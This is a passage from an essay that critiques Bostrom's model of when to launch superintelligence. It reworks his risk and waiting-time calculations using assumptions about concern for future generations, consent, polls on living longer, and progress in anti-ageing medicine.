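One reader reran Bostrom's second model, supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. For a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait cuts the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Bostrom's case for haste therefore holds only if people are almost completely indifferent to the future of humanity. Most people are not that selfish, even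 if few would agree to wait ten million years.

### Consent

A patient decides whether to have surgery, and a failed operation kills only the patient. Häggström complained that Bostrom never mentioned consent. He accepted that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and instead proposed requiring the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar point by saying that someone can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

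His own formula shows why consent would be hard to get. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a person with 10 years left to live should want to launch once it falls to about 48 per cent, while a person with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. No launch date suits them both, so whoever chooses the date will be risking someone's life against that person's wishes.

People may also want longer lives less than Bostrom assumed. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Thirty-eight per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no, although two-thirds thought that most other people would say yes. Some of those who said no were probably imagining extra decades of frailty, and they might change their minds if they saw healthy people of 110. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute,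 which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should build it until it was proved safe, or that nobody should build it at all, so a vote held now would probably go against building it.

### What delay would cost

Bostrom's comparison also depends on what happens without superintelligence. His first model assumes that people would then live 40 more years and die. But researchers are already working on ageing, and AI short of superintelligence can help them. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins, and that the new versions raised certain markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold in cells in a dish.

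If ordinary research would eventually produce the same 1,400-year lives, delaying superintelligence would lose only the lives of people who died before that research succeeded. On Bostrom's figures, if the research took 50 years, about 29 per cent of the people now alive would survive to benefit, and the largest risk worth taking to launch superintelligence at once would fall from 97 per cent to 69 per cent. If it took 20 years, about 61 per cent would survive, and the largest risk worth taking would be 38 per cent.

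Bostrom accepted the principle. He wrote that an effective treatment for ageing could make it sensible to postpone superintelligence for decades, and agreed in the discussion that progress in cryonics would help in the same way. He did not estimate how likely such a treatment was, though the paper works through many other uncertainties. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect one within 20 years. Superintelligence might find one sooner, but it would still have to test the treatment on people, and measuring the effect on ten years of ageing would take ten years.

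Even if medicine only doubled the time people had left, from 40 years to 80, the best wait in the first row of Bostrom's timing table would grow from 8 months to about six and a half years. The risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 10.
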